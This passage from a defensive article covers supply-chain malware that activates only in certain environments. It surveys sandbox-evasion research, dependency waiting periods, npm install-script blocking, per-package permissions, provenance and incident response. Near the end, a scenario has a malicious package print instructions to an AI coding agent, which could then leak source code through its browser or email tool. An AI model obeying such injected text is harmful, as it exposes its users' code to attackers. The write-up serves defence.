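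Encryption alone is weaker evidence of malice. Wang and colleagues found it in 1,060 of their 2,961 malicious packages, but honest developers also encrypt code to protect it from copying, and the legitimate tool PyArmor can tie a Python script to one machine. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the package has a reason to encrypt its code or restrict where it runs. A date formatter has no need to run code that only one computer can decrypt, so a registry or company can reject it without finding the key.

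## Can different test environments expose a gate?

Different test environments can expose a gate if at least one of them opens it. A defender runs the same package in two environments that differ in one respect, such as the presence of CI variables, and compares what it does. If the package contacts a server in only one of them, the difference shows an analyst where to look, even if nobody yet knows what the package checks. But programs also behave differently by chance, so a difference doesn't always mean there is a gate.

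### Two event lists and a distance

Suppose a version of the date package starts a second program only if CI variables are present. The second program writes "hello" to a log file and looks up the address of example.com. An analyst runs the package twice without the variables and once with them, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same machine.

| Run 1, no CI variables | Run 2, no CI variables | Run 3, CI variables |
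|---|---|---|
| Create settings.json | Create settings.json | Create settings.json |
| Create dates.txt | Create dates.txt | Create dates.txt |
| Create cache-7f3a | Create cache-c21e | Create cache-09bd |
| | | Start a second program |
| | | Create hello.log |
| | | Look up example.com |

A common way to compare two such lists is the Jaccard distance. If A and B are the sets of events in two runs, it is:

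- J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if the runs contain the same events and 1 if they have none in common. Runs 1 and 3 contain seven different events between them and share two of these, so their distance is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. But the distance between runs 1 and 2 is 0.5, even in the same environment. The package gives its cache file a random name, and this alone would cause a false alarm if the analyst treated every difference as a gate.

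Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011), in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, reduce this problem by running each sample several times in each sandbox. For two sandboxes, their score is:

- E = D − max(V₁, V₂)

D is the largest distance between a run in one sandbox and a run in the other. V₁ and V₂ are the largest distances between runs within each sandbox. If a repeat of run 3 also differed only in its cache name, the example would score 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.21. Their tool, Disarm, also replaces random file names with a common label. This makes runs 1 and 2 identical, reduces the distance between runs 1 and 3 to 0.5, and raises the score to 0.5. Disarm flags samples that score above 0.4, so it would detect the gate only with the label.

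Of 1,686 malware samples, about a quarter made different lasting changes even between runs in the same sandbox. Counting any such difference as a sign of evasion would have flagged 990 samples (59%) across the four sandboxes, while Disarm flagged 431 (26%).

### How much behaviour varies by chance

Suppose an honest program refreshes its cache in half of its runs, at random. If a tester runs it once in each of two environments, there is a 50% chance that the refresh appears in only one. Write p for the chance of the event in any run and k for the number of runs in each environment. The chance that the event appears in every run in one environment and in none in the other is:

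- 2pᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ

With three runs in each environment, the chance falls to about 3%. However, a tester who ignored every event that did not appear in all three runs would also ignore most payloads that run at random. For example, one that runs one time in six would appear in all three only about 0.5% of the time. Repeated runs therefore help a tester judge minor differences, but a date-handling package that reads an SSH key even once needs an explanation.

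Malware's behavior also varies a lot between ordinary computers. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, studied 7.6 million program runs on 5.4 million Windows computers in 2018. The number of actions a program took varied six times as much between machines for malware as for harmless programs. Some of this variation had nothing to do with avoiding analysts. For example, the Ramnit worm exploited a weakness in Windows 7 only if it didn't already have administrator rights.

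File names collected from three computers were enough to recognise an average of 90% of a sample's runs, and using more than four computers added little. This is encouraging for anyone who can run only a few test environments. But it is weak evidence about gates that target very few machines, because a payload that runs on one machine in a thousand would barely affect the average.

### Replaying one machine's answers on another

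*Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, 2010) described a way to remove many chance differences between runs. The system ran malware on a reference machine and recorded its system calls and Windows' answers. It then ran the malware again in the Anubis analysis sandbox. Whenever the malware read a file, a Windows setting, the network or the time, the system supplied the recorded answer.

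A program that receives the same answers should make the same requests. If it doesn't, it has probably detected something other than the recorded answers, such as the sandbox's slower speed or an error in its simulated processor. The comparison allowed for a few extra or missing requests, because small timing differences can cause them in any program.

Balzarotti and colleagues tested ten malware samples known not to check for virtual machines. Five of the ten behaved differently on the two systems when run without the recorded answers, but all ten matched when the answers were replayed. Their method also flagged all six versions of a remote-control program that they had modified to check for virtual machines. Recording and replaying added about 1% to the running time on average.

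Comparing a sandbox run with a run on a reference machine does not flag most environment gates, because a check for a file or a user name returns the same result on both systems. If the reference machine meets the gate's condition, the sandbox does too and records the payload. Otherwise, both runs look clean. The choice of reference machine therefore matters more than the comparison.

### BareCloud

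If malware recognises every test machine as a sandbox, the runs may show no difference. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) therefore used real computers with no monitoring software as the reference. A small program started the malware and then deleted itself. BareCloud compared the disk before and after the run, captured network traffic from outside the machine, and restored a clean disk for the next sample. It could not detect a process that started and ended without leaving a lasting change or using the network.

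BareCloud ran each sample at the same time in three other sandboxes, each built on a different kind of simulated or virtual machine. Running all four systems together reduced the chance that an attacker's server would answer one system and not another. BareCloud also gave them the same software and the same answers to requests for internet addresses.

Kirat and colleagues measured the similarity of the results at several levels, starting with the kind of object the malware changed, then the object's name and what the malware did to it. Two runs that each created a file with a random name would still match at the first level. In a test on 111 evasive samples and 119 others, the method detected 40% of the evasive samples without a false alarm at the strictest useful threshold.

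At that threshold, BareCloud flagged 5,835 of 110,005 samples, or 5.3%. The number of evasive samples could be much higher, since BareCloud missed 60% of the evasive samples in the test at that threshold. Some of the 5,835 could also be false alarms. A system with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would have about a 5% chance of raising none on 119 samples, but would raise roughly 2,700 on the larger set. The most convincing cases are the 2,530 samples that made lasting changes on real hardware and none in the other three sandboxes.

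BareCloud was suited to finding avoidance gates because the four systems had the same software. If a sample acted only on machines with a particular company's host name, all four runs would probably have shown no malicious behavior.

### From hidden virtual machines to signs of use

BareCloud was part of a longer effort to make sandboxes harder to recognise. Developers first tried to hide the signs of a virtual machine. According to Balzarotti and colleagues, the settings database of a typical Windows installation on VMware contained the word "VMware" more than 300 times. Even Ether, a sandbox designed to be undetectable, had simulated devices that malware could recognise.

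Real hardware removes those clues, but a real computer can still look unused. Operators usually reset a sandbox to the same clean state after every test, which deletes its history. Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017), in *Spotless Sandboxes*, call the missing traces "wear and tear". These include old network records, entries in system logs and the remains of deleted programs.

The researchers collected such traces from 270 users' computers and from sandboxes belonging to 16 vendors, then trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. It correctly classified 92.86% of a test set of 49 sandbox records and 49 users' computers, misclassifying two sandbox records as real computers and five computers as sandboxes. Its accuracy stayed above 90% after the researchers removed 20 of its most useful features, so making a few traces look realistic would not have hidden the sandboxes.

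Miramirkhani and colleagues also found that a sandbox's traces of past use have to be consistent with its stated age. Many sandboxes were supposedly years old but had the history of a much newer machine. The researchers offered their statistical models of ageing to help operators make that history more believable.

Signs of use matter less for code that targets CI, because a freshly restored sandbox already resembles a hosted runner.

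### Traces of AI tools

A more recent idea is that malware could recognise real computers by their AI software. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, published in July 2026, tested how well this could work. Researchers at Louisiana State University searched files from 284 open-source AI projects for traces that such software leaves on a computer: folders, environment variables, network ports and Python packages. Their main list has 450 traces, which came from 41 of the projects according to the paper's detailed counts, although its summary gives the number as 284. A second list, drawn from a larger group of projects, has 4,150 traces.

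The researchers turned the lists into small Windows programs that needed no administrator rights. In February 2026 they ran these programs on seven sandbox platforms and on three real computers with AI tools. They also ran 269 older checks for virtual machines, but these did not distinguish the sandboxes from the real computers. The real computers triggered 9.1% of the older checks on average, more than any sandbox, and many of the triggers came from virtualisation features that Windows 11 turns on by default.

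Twelve AI traces appeared on the real computers and in none of the sandboxes. They included settings folders for coding assistants, stored models, an API key and local servers for AI work. The total number of traces distinguished real computers from sandboxes less clearly. The real computer with the fewest had 1.8% of the 450 traces, while the sandbox with the most had 1.3%. Since 1.8% is only eight traces, malware that required all twelve would have stayed inactive on that computer.

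To test whether AI software leaves these traces, the researchers installed it on a clean Windows 11 machine in 214 steps. At the start, the machine had none of the twelve traces and looked much like a sandbox. By the end, it had 17.8% of the longer list, up from 0.6%, while the share for the older checks stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%. Python packages accounted for 719 of the final 735 traces, partly because installing one package can install many others. The experiment shows that installing AI tools leaves traces, but not what a typical developer's computer contains, because few people install software from a list of AI projects.

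The researchers then tried to fake the traces, starting with empty folders and adding environment variables, open ports, packages and data. When they faked everything they could, the machine showed 39.6% of the traces on the longer list. The three real computers showed 0.4% to 2.4%, so a sandbox like this would stand out for having too much AI software.

Closer inspection showed that four of the five items were fake or incomplete. For example, the API key had the wrong format, and nothing responded properly on an open port. The fifth item was a genuine folder left over from the installation experiment, so none of the fakes passed. The study concludes that convincing imitations take far more effort than the checks that expose them. That is true of these fakes, but a sandbox operator could install the real tools once and copy the machine for every test. The study did not measure how much work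 it would take to keep such a machine up to date.

Three computers with identical hardware are too few to show how common the traces are, and each program ran only once on each system. The programs also worked only on Windows, so the study provides little evidence about Linux, which many CI runners use. Attackers targeting developers might accept missing those without AI tools, since 62% of professional developers in a survey cited by the study used an AI coding assistant. The researchers measured an opportunity for evasion and do not claim that any malware uses these checks.

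### Making the sandbox look like a target

Defenders can take advantage of an attacker's preference for certain machines. Write φ(e) for the facts that the code reads about environment e. If nothing else affects the gate, then:

- If φ(sandbox) = φ(target), then g(sandbox) = g(target)

The sandbox only has to match the target in the facts that the code checks. For example, setting CI variables would have made SANDWORM_MODE skip its two-day delay, and setting an agent marker should open an agent-only gate.

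Lindorfer and colleagues saw the same effect with ordinary software. Four of their samples replaced part of Java, which they could do only in sandboxes where Java was installed. Other samples needed Microsoft Office or a file-sharing program. These samples were not necessarily trying to avoid analysis, but the behavior that depended on this software did not appear in sandboxes without it.

Many programs that steal data also need something to steal, so a test environment can include decoy credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that give no access to anything valuable. BareCloud's machines had documents, a browser history and saved logins for social networks, and Kirat and colleagues say these let them see behaviour that a machine without them would not have shown. To demonstrate such a theft, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Pack-A-Mal*, added code to a malicious package and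 ran it in their sandbox, and a test server standing in for the attacker's received an SSH key.

A sandbox can record when a program opens a decoy file, but some decoys provide evidence even after the run. If the defender puts a different decoy token in each sandbox and somebody later tries to use one, the defender knows which package stole it. This works even if the package encrypted its network traffic.

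Some malware tests a credential before acting. Shai-Hulud 2.0 could spread only with a working npm token, so a made-up token would not have revealed that behaviour. A real token for an empty account might reveal it, but the worm could then publish malware from that account. Connecting the sandbox to an imitation registry that accepts the made-up token is safer, but malware can sometimes recognise imitation services. Lindorfer and colleagues describe spam software that contacted Google's mail server and checked for the expected greeting, which the sandbox's substitute server did not give.

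A company can go further than a public scanning service by testing code in a copy of its own CI runner, with the real project name, user name and folder layout but only decoy secrets. This could open a gate meant for that company alone, and even unlock an environment-keyed payload if the copy includes the property that supplies the key.

Decoy environments also need some variety. Anubis gave its machines names made of "pc" and a random number, and malware began checking for that pattern. Names in the same format as those of real runners would be harder to single out.

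### Moving the clock

A tester can sometimes open a time gate by changing the date. If the date package waits 48 hours after installation, the tester has to install it first, then set the clock three days ahead and run it again. Changing the clock before installation doesn't work, because the package counts the 48 hours from the new date.

If the gate opens during a particular period, the tester can try dates spread over the year. To be sure of hitting a period of length w within a total time T, the number of runs needed is about:

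- n = T / w

Sixteen test runs, with dates spaced evenly through the year, will find a gate that is open for the 23 days from 9 to 31 July. The NetSky worm's attack lasted three hours on one day. Finding a period that short would take 2,920 runs for each year searched, so it is better to read the date from the code or solve for it.

Malware can also get the time from somewhere other than the computer's clock. Lindorfer and colleagues list a sample that read it from Yahoo's home page. A sandbox can alter such replies only if it recognises them. Moving the clock far ahead can also make the certificates that websites use to prove their identity appear to have expired. A secure download may then fail, which can stop the payload from running.

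Changing the date does not help if the malware delays itself with calculations, because the processor must do them whatever the clock shows. For example, Kirat and colleagues describe how malware could encrypt its payload with a weak key and then have to guess the key when it runs. Balzarotti and colleagues see no simple answer to delayed checks except running the malware for longer.

### Choosing what to change

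If a tester changes one setting at a time, any difference in behavior is easy to explain, but the tester will miss a payload that needs, for example, both CI variables and a later date. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, too many to try for every package, but six well-chosen runs can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair of settings. If one run looks suspicious, the tester can change its settings individually to find which ones matter.

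Each change also has innocent effects that a tester should expect.

| Change | What it may reveal | Innocent differences |
|---|---|---|
| Add CI variables | Code that waits for a CI runner | No colours, progress bar or questions |
| Remove CI variables | Code that avoids CI runners | The same differences in reverse |
| Add an agent marker | Code that waits for an AI agent | Plainer or more detailed output |
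| Add decoy credentials | Code that stops if there is nothing to steal | A tool reads its own login file |
| Move the clock after installation | A delayed payload | Expired caches and update checks |
| Switch from Linux to Windows | Code written for one system | Different file names and commands |

### How package-analysis services test today

Package Analysis, the Open Source Security Foundation's sandbox, runs packages inside nested containers. Vu and colleagues explain that it installs a package, imports it into a program and then executes it, recording the files, commands and network addresses involved. Their version, Pack-A-Mal, also records system calls and uses a set of rules to search the record for suspicious behaviour. They kept Package Analysis's default running time of 10 seconds.

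*DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that tests Python packages on a cluster of Raspberry Pi computers. It installs each package on a randomly chosen one and records 120 seconds of activity during and just after the installation. It flagged 11 packages on PyPI that the registry considered harmless. The researchers confirmed six as malicious, and PyPI removed four.

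The two designs would miss different things. DySec records long enough to outlast SANDWORM_MODE's opening pause of up to 30 seconds, but it only installs packages, and that worm started when a program imported one. Package Analysis does import the package, but a 10-second run would usually end before the pause did. Raspberry Pi computers also have ARM processors, so they cannot directly run a payload compiled for the Intel-type processors in many CI runners.

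Neither design runs the same package in two environments and compares the results. Package Analysis varies what it does with the package, and DySec has machines with several versions of Python but tests each package on only one version. According to *PFUZZER* (Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni, 2025), manual analysis is still the main way to find behaviour that appears only when a machine meets the malware's conditions.

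Testing in more environments would be practical for some registries. Six runs of two minutes each take 12 minutes per package. At that speed, five machines could test the roughly 560 PyPI packages a day that the 90-day PyFEX trial examined. The npm registry would need about 115 machines at its 2021 rate of nearly 14,000 releases a day.

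## What limits the damage when detection fails?

Several measures limit what a payload can do even if nobody notices its gate. For example, a payload can't steal passwords from a build that holds none. Other measures work only if somebody recognises the malicious code in time. The table starts with the measures that depend least on detection.

| Measure | Does someone have to recognise the malicious code? |
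|---|---|
| Keeping secrets away from untrusted code | No |
| Blocking outbound network traffic | No |
| Permissions for each package | No, if they leave out something the payload needs |
| Pinned versions | No, until the project updates |
| Turning off install scripts | No, but this covers only code that starts during installation |
| Signed provenance and reproducible builds | No, but they reveal only some kinds of tampering |
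| Monitoring in production | Yes, from what the payload does |
| Waiting before adopting a release | Yes, and before the wait ends |

### Pinned versions and waiting periods

A project pins its dependencies when its lockfile names an exact version of each package and every install uses those versions. If an attacker then publishes a malicious release, the project keeps the old one, regardless of which environments trigger the malicious code. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious. The project also has to update eventually, because old versions accumulate known security flaws.

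Automatic updates can make this protection short-lived. Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, proposes updates to a project when new versions of its dependencies appear. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2% of Dependabot's update schedules were daily and other software automatically merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals.

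A project that uses a waiting period, or cooldown, ignores any release younger than a set age, in the hope that somebody will expose a malicious one before then. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time.

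These numbers come from attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, so we can learn little from them about the slowest discoveries. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, too long for any practical waiting period to have kept it out.

A long time gate weakens the method, because the payload may not run anywhere until the wait is over. Write W for the waiting period, L for the delay before the payload first runs on anyone's machine, and d for the time from then until the registry removes the release. If defenders notice the release only once its payload runs, the wait keeps it out when:

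- L + d < W

In the table, d is 3.1 hours. The second and third delays are the minimum and maximum for SANDWORM_MODE's second stage, and the fourth is SUNBURST's shortest wait.

| Delay before the payload runs | Removal after release | One-day wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| 48 hours | 51 hours | Fails | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
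| 96 hours | 99 hours | Fails | Fails | Keeps it out |
| 12 days | About 12 days | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The table is too pessimistic in two ways. First, a scanner that reads code can flag a package before the payload runs, and Raj's company reported flagging SANDWORM_MODE within minutes. Second, a delay that starts at installation runs separately on each machine. In the second row, a project with a one-day wait installs the package at hour 24, so the payload would start there at hour 72. If the team hears about the removal, it has 21 hours from then to delete the package. Late adopters don't get this extra time when a payload starts everywhere on a fixed date.

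Target gates are a more serious problem. If the payload runs only inside one company, that company learns nothing by letting others run the code first, unless one of them reads it.

People also disagree about whether waiting to install new releases is fair and whether it would keep working. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the developer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected them. Cal Paterson objects that those who wait are free-riding on the people who install first and get hacked. Woodruff replies that those who wait rely on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, doubts that Woodruff's figures would hold if waiting became standard. Woodruff's reply is the more important point for gated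 code, because early adopters may see nothing at all, so the value of waiting depends mostly on companies that inspect the release.

Few projects waited before adopting new releases when they had to turn the feature on themselves. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had turned it on by the end of April 2026, most often with a seven-day delay. Of the 75 that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from a code-checking tool. In July, GitHub made a three-day delay the default in Dependabot, and pnpm has a one-day default. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm still accepts a younger release if no older one fits, unless the user has set the delay explicitly.

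The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive later. Dependabot therefore proposes known security updates immediately, but a fix that nobody has labelled as a security fix has to wait. The wait also has a technical gap for GitHub Actions, the components of CI workflows, because Dependabot measures their age from the date of the underlying code change. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, points out that code written 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait.

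### What npm version 12 stops

npm 12 became generally available on 8 July 2026, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. Its block on dependencies' install scripts, which GitHub confirms is on by default, works whatever a script would have checked, because an unapproved script never starts.

GitHub says version 12 also blocks npm's old practice of compiling any package that contained a certain build file, even if the package had no install script. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that packages npm fetched directly from a Git repository could change which program npm used as Git, and so run code even when the user had turned scripts off. Version 12 refuses such packages by default, along with those from arbitrary web addresses.

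The change would have affected most known npm malware. Cornelissen and Balliu (2025), in *NodeShield*, collected malware samples to test a protection tool, and 1,594 of the 1,635 usable samples attacked during installation. But attackers chose that moment while it worked, and they can move the same code elsewhere. The change can also disrupt honest projects, since packages that need compiling may fail until someone approves their scripts. The blogger Robert adds that the project's own scripts still run.

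Code that runs when a program loads the package can still read environment variables, open files, start other programs and use the network, all with the program's permissions. On a CI runner, this may happen seconds after installation, when the tests start. SANDWORM_MODE already worked this way. A configuration file in a project can also start a payload without any installation.

### Secrets, tokens and separate jobs

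To steal a password, a payload has to read it and then send it somewhere. For this reason, insanitybit recommends separating network access from access to secrets, so that no untrusted code has both. Defenders can apply these restrictions without knowing the conditions that trigger the payload.

Many builds have access to secrets they don't need. Installing public packages and running ordinary tests usually doesn't require a publishing token or cloud password. A runner without an npm token could not have spread Shai-Hulud 2.0. The worm might have deleted files there instead, but deleting files on a disposable runner does little damage.

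A job that does need a credential can get one that expires soon and allows only one task. Trusted publishing does this for package releases. The registry recognises a particular CI workflow and accepts a temporary credential from it, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent token. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from CI the "number one thing" a project can do against these attacks. Trusted publishing works only with supported CI services, so some maintainers still depend on permanent tokens.

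A short-lived credential can't be misused after it expires, but malware can still steal and use it during the job. In the TanStack attack, malware took the temporary credential from the runner's memory and published every malicious version within six minutes, so even a credential that lasted ten minutes would have given it enough time. A credential can also grant more access than the job needs. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports developers' concern that one compromised workflow can obtain credentials for every package tied to its repository.

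With staged publishing, CI uploads the release, but npm doesn't make it public until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have interrupted the automatic spread if the maintainer had noticed that the release was unexpected. Projects can opt in today. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) says that from about January 2027, tokens that skip the second factor will no longer be able to publish directly.

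Separate jobs keep the publishing credential away from the code under test. One job installs the packages, another runs the tests, and a third publishes the finished file without running anything from the dependencies. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that sets standards for secure builds, explains what happened when TanStack's workflows were less separate:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and a workflow that checks proposed changes ran the attacker's code.
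2. That code altered a cache of packages, which GitHub shared between workflows.
3. The release workflow loaded the cache, so the malware ran where it could obtain the publishing credential.

Separate jobs would therefore not have been enough if they still shared a cache that untrusted code could change. GitHub restricted such changes in June. Separation also doesn't stop a payload in the build job from altering the finished file, as SUNSPOT did by changing Orion's source code. The publishing job will then release the altered version.

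An outbound allowlist permits connections only to named servers. It stops a payload from contacting an attacker's own server, whether to fetch more code or to send stolen data. But attackers can still use permitted services. Shai-Hulud 2.0 uploaded its victims' secrets to GitHub, which many builds have to reach. Some tools are also unfinished. GitHub's network firewall for CI runners is a preview that records outbound traffic but cannot yet block it. Cutting off the network entirely is more reliable and suits tests that need no outside service.

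### Permissions for each package

A date-formatting package normally runs with the same permissions as the application that uses it, though it needs almost none of them. Cornelissen and Balliu's tool, NodeShield, gives each JavaScript package its own permissions. The seven permissions cover files, the network, system information, other programs, cryptography, native code, and code generated at run time.

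NodeShield wraps each file of a package so that the code can access only the functions on the package's list. It also blocks the package from loading other packages it has not declared. If the date package has no permissions and a new release tries to open a file, NodeShield can stop the program. Reading an environment variable requires the system permission, so a release that checks for CI variables would fail at that check, before reaching the payload.

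Cornelissen and Balliu tested 67 malware samples from 46 packages and report that NodeShield could have stopped 66. It missed node-ipc because the previous, harmless version already had permission to use files and the network, and the attack needed nothing else. A network permission covers every destination, so NodeShield couldn't distinguish the old use from the new one.

The score of 66 out of 67 is encouraging but overstates the tool's effectiveness. Of the 46 packages, 37 were malicious from the start, so there was no earlier version to compare. NodeShield can work out permissions from a package's code, but if the package is malicious, this may grant the permissions the attacker wants. A developer then has to notice that they are excessive to stop the attack. The test also included only five of the 1,594 samples that attacked during installation, because each needed manual preparation.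 Cornelissen and Balliu recommend other tools for install scripts, which may not be written in JavaScript.

NodeShield slowed servers only modestly, adding less than a millisecond to each response and reducing the number of requests a server could handle by at most 12%. It increased memory use by 43% to 251%, and some short command-line programs took several times as long to run. It worked with 83 of 86 real packages and applications.

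In a test on 24 harmless applications, NodeShield raised 18 false alarms and correctly allowed at least 387 uses of permissions. The test ran only 15% of the applications' code on average, so ordinary use could trigger more false alarms. When a project updated existing packages, fewer than one permission changed per update on average, so reviewing permissions took little work. New packages brought more permissions to review, up to about 13 per change in one project.

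### One setup for an AI agent

Suppose a team asks an AI coding agent to upgrade the date package and adapt the project to it. The new release carries a payload that copies any secrets it finds, and nobody has noticed its gate. The team divides the work as follows:

1. A fetch job downloads the exact versions in the lockfile, with install scripts off. It can reach only the package registry.
2. The agent's commands run in a container with a copy of the project, no secrets and no network. The program that talks to the language model runs outside the container.
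3. Tests run in a fresh container with the same limits.
4. A person reviews the agent's changes, and another isolated job builds the release from them.
5. A publishing job uploads the finished file with a temporary credential, and a maintainer approves it.

The table shows what the payload could reach if its gate opened at the first opportunity.

| Stage | What the payload could read | What it could change |
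|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Nothing, because it does not run | Nothing |
| Agent's container | The project's source code | Project files, and the output the agent reads |
| Tests | The project's source code | Test results |
| Build | The project's source code | The finished release |
| Publish | Nothing, because it does not run | Nothing |

The payload finds no credentials at any stage and cannot contact its author directly, but it could still cause harm. It could add a configuration file that runs a command when a developer next opens the project, so the reviewer has to check every changed file, including hidden ones. It could also print instructions for the agent. If the agent follows them and has a web browser or an email account outside the container, it could send the source code out through that tool despite the container's network block.

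Changes to the finished release are harder to spot because the reviewer has read only the source. A second build on another machine can reveal the change only if the payload behaves differently there.

If the payload is set to run only in production, it does nothing during these five steps. It first runs after the team ships the date package as part of its application, in the same environment as the real database passwords. The agent's container protects the development work but not the servers, which need their own network limits and permissions.

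The setup also takes effort to maintain. Some tasks need a live database or an outside service, and each exception gives the payload another system it can reach. A test database of invented records is safer than a connection to the real one.

### Signed provenance and reproducible builds

Provenance is a signed record of the source repository, workflow and build service a package came from. It lets a user reject a package that is labeled as coming from one project but was built elsewhere. An attacker who has only a stolen publishing token usually cannot produce the project's normal record.

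TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance. It correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's runner, because the attacker's code ran inside that workflow. SLSA concludes, "A signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." The signature proved which process had produced each package, but not that the process had run only the maintainers' code.

Some news reports credited the packages with SLSA Build Level 3, but SLSA says that npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authentic record of the build. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache or reach the signing key. A build service that met Level 3 would have blocked this route, although the unsafe workflow that let the attacker in would have remained.

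The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both workflow runs that published it failed. An alert for any release from a failed run could have warned the maintainers within minutes. Instead, they heard from outside researchers, who found the attack in about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that a payload that didn't break the tests might have lasted much longer.

Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another malicious release with valid provenance, from August 2026. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had released through the projects' own trusted publishing.

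Missing provenance is a more useful warning when a project's earlier releases had it. An optional pnpm rule refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. It would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases Santos-Grueiro studied, all from packages with earlier evidence. It also refused to install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

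Reproducible builds test something different. Write A(s, m) for the file that machine m produces from source code s. A build is reproducible if any two suitable machines give the same file:

- A(s, m₁) = A(s, m₂)

If an independent machine produces a different file from the same source, something other than the source affected one of the builds. SLSA notes that a rebuilder with its own infrastructure would not have used TanStack's altered cache. A clean rebuild of Orion would also have lacked the SUNBURST backdoor. For XZ Utils, the rebuilder would have had to start from the public repository, because the release archive contained the line that activated the backdoor.

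Comparing builds from different machines takes work, because many builds record the time or other details that vary. The comparison also cannot expose a gate in the public source code, because every machine builds the same package, gate included. Accurate provenance would not expose the gate either, since it would only point to the repository that contains it.

### When a gate opens in production

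A payload that runs only in production may start months after anyone last examined the package. Monitoring can still catch it when it reads credentials or contacts a new server, but the evidence is often spread across several logs.

Tan and colleagues measured this problem with SynthChain, a set of seven staged attacks based on real malicious packages and campaigns. The attacks covered Python, npm and C++ software on Windows, on Linux and in containers. One copied the 3CX attack, another stole CI credentials, and a third used a machine-learning model with a hidden trigger. The researchers recorded about 590,000 events from 11 types of log, including process activity, system records and network traffic. They knew what the attacker had done from the attack tool's records and analysis of the payloads, so they could check which steps appeared in each log.

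Even the best single source revealed fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps. Combining two complementary sources revealed about 1.6 times as many. That improvement would raise 40% to 64%, which still leaves out more than a third of the steps. The choice of sources mattered more than their number, which makes sense because a second log of the same activity adds little.

Tan and colleagues identified three ways reconstruction failed, each of which could affect the date package. A phase, such as the package reading a password, may be missing because no log covered it. Attribution may fail, so the team sees a connection to an unknown server but cannot link it to the package. An event may also be ambiguous because a legitimate program does the same thing.

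The experiment tested whether the evidence existed, but not whether a busy team would notice it. It also covered only seven attacks, a small sample, and did not include code that stays dormant for months. Such a delay would make attribution even harder, so records of which package versions ran on which servers are worth keeping long after the detailed logs are gone.

Outbound traffic is a good second source of evidence for many servers. A production application often contacts a short, stable list of services, so a new destination stands out more than it would on a developer's laptop. A payload that sends data through one of those services would still blend in.

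### Responding to an infection

When a team learns that a package was malicious, it should treat every environment that ran the code as exposed, including those where nothing seemed to happen. The code may have stolen secrets there without leaving evidence. If it didn't run its payload because its trigger conditions weren't met, the payload may still be there and run later. A team that cannot tell which happened needs to replace the credentials in case they were stolen and remove the code in case it is still waiting to run.

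Missing a single credential during cleanup can do serious harm, as it did at Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software. Its runners executed the TanStack malware at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, within about a minute of the first malicious release. A one-day wait before installing new releases would probably have kept it out. The company detected the activity that day and replaced many credentials, but missed one. Grafana Labs (2026) later found that attackers had compromised a workflow it had "originally deemed not impacted".

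Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers first used the missed credential 60 hours after the infection and began copying the company's repositories about six hours later. They then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. Its investigation found no access to customers' production systems. Nothing in the review suggests that an environment gate made the workflow look clean, but a gate could easily cause the same mistake.

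After confirming the second intrusion, the company took about 30 hours to suspend or replace every credential the attackers might have reached. Later checks included scans of 1,200 repositories and audits of 280 GitHub applications. Replacing every credential on the first day would have been disruptive, but probably much less so than the weeks of work that followed.

A team can find the affected environments from lockfiles, installation records and saved container images. It should disconnect each machine before revoking its tokens, because revoking them could trigger file deletion in the TanStack wave. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket advised replacing npm tokens first, then GitHub, Amazon cloud, secret-store and Kubernetes credentials. That order starts with the tokens that can spread a worm, but the team still has to replace every credential on the list.

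Removing a package from the registry doesn't delete copies elsewhere. Guo and colleagues found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main mirrors of PyPI. A company's own package cache can also keep a bad version, so a rebuilt machine may reinstall it unless the team first clears the cache and changes the lockfile.
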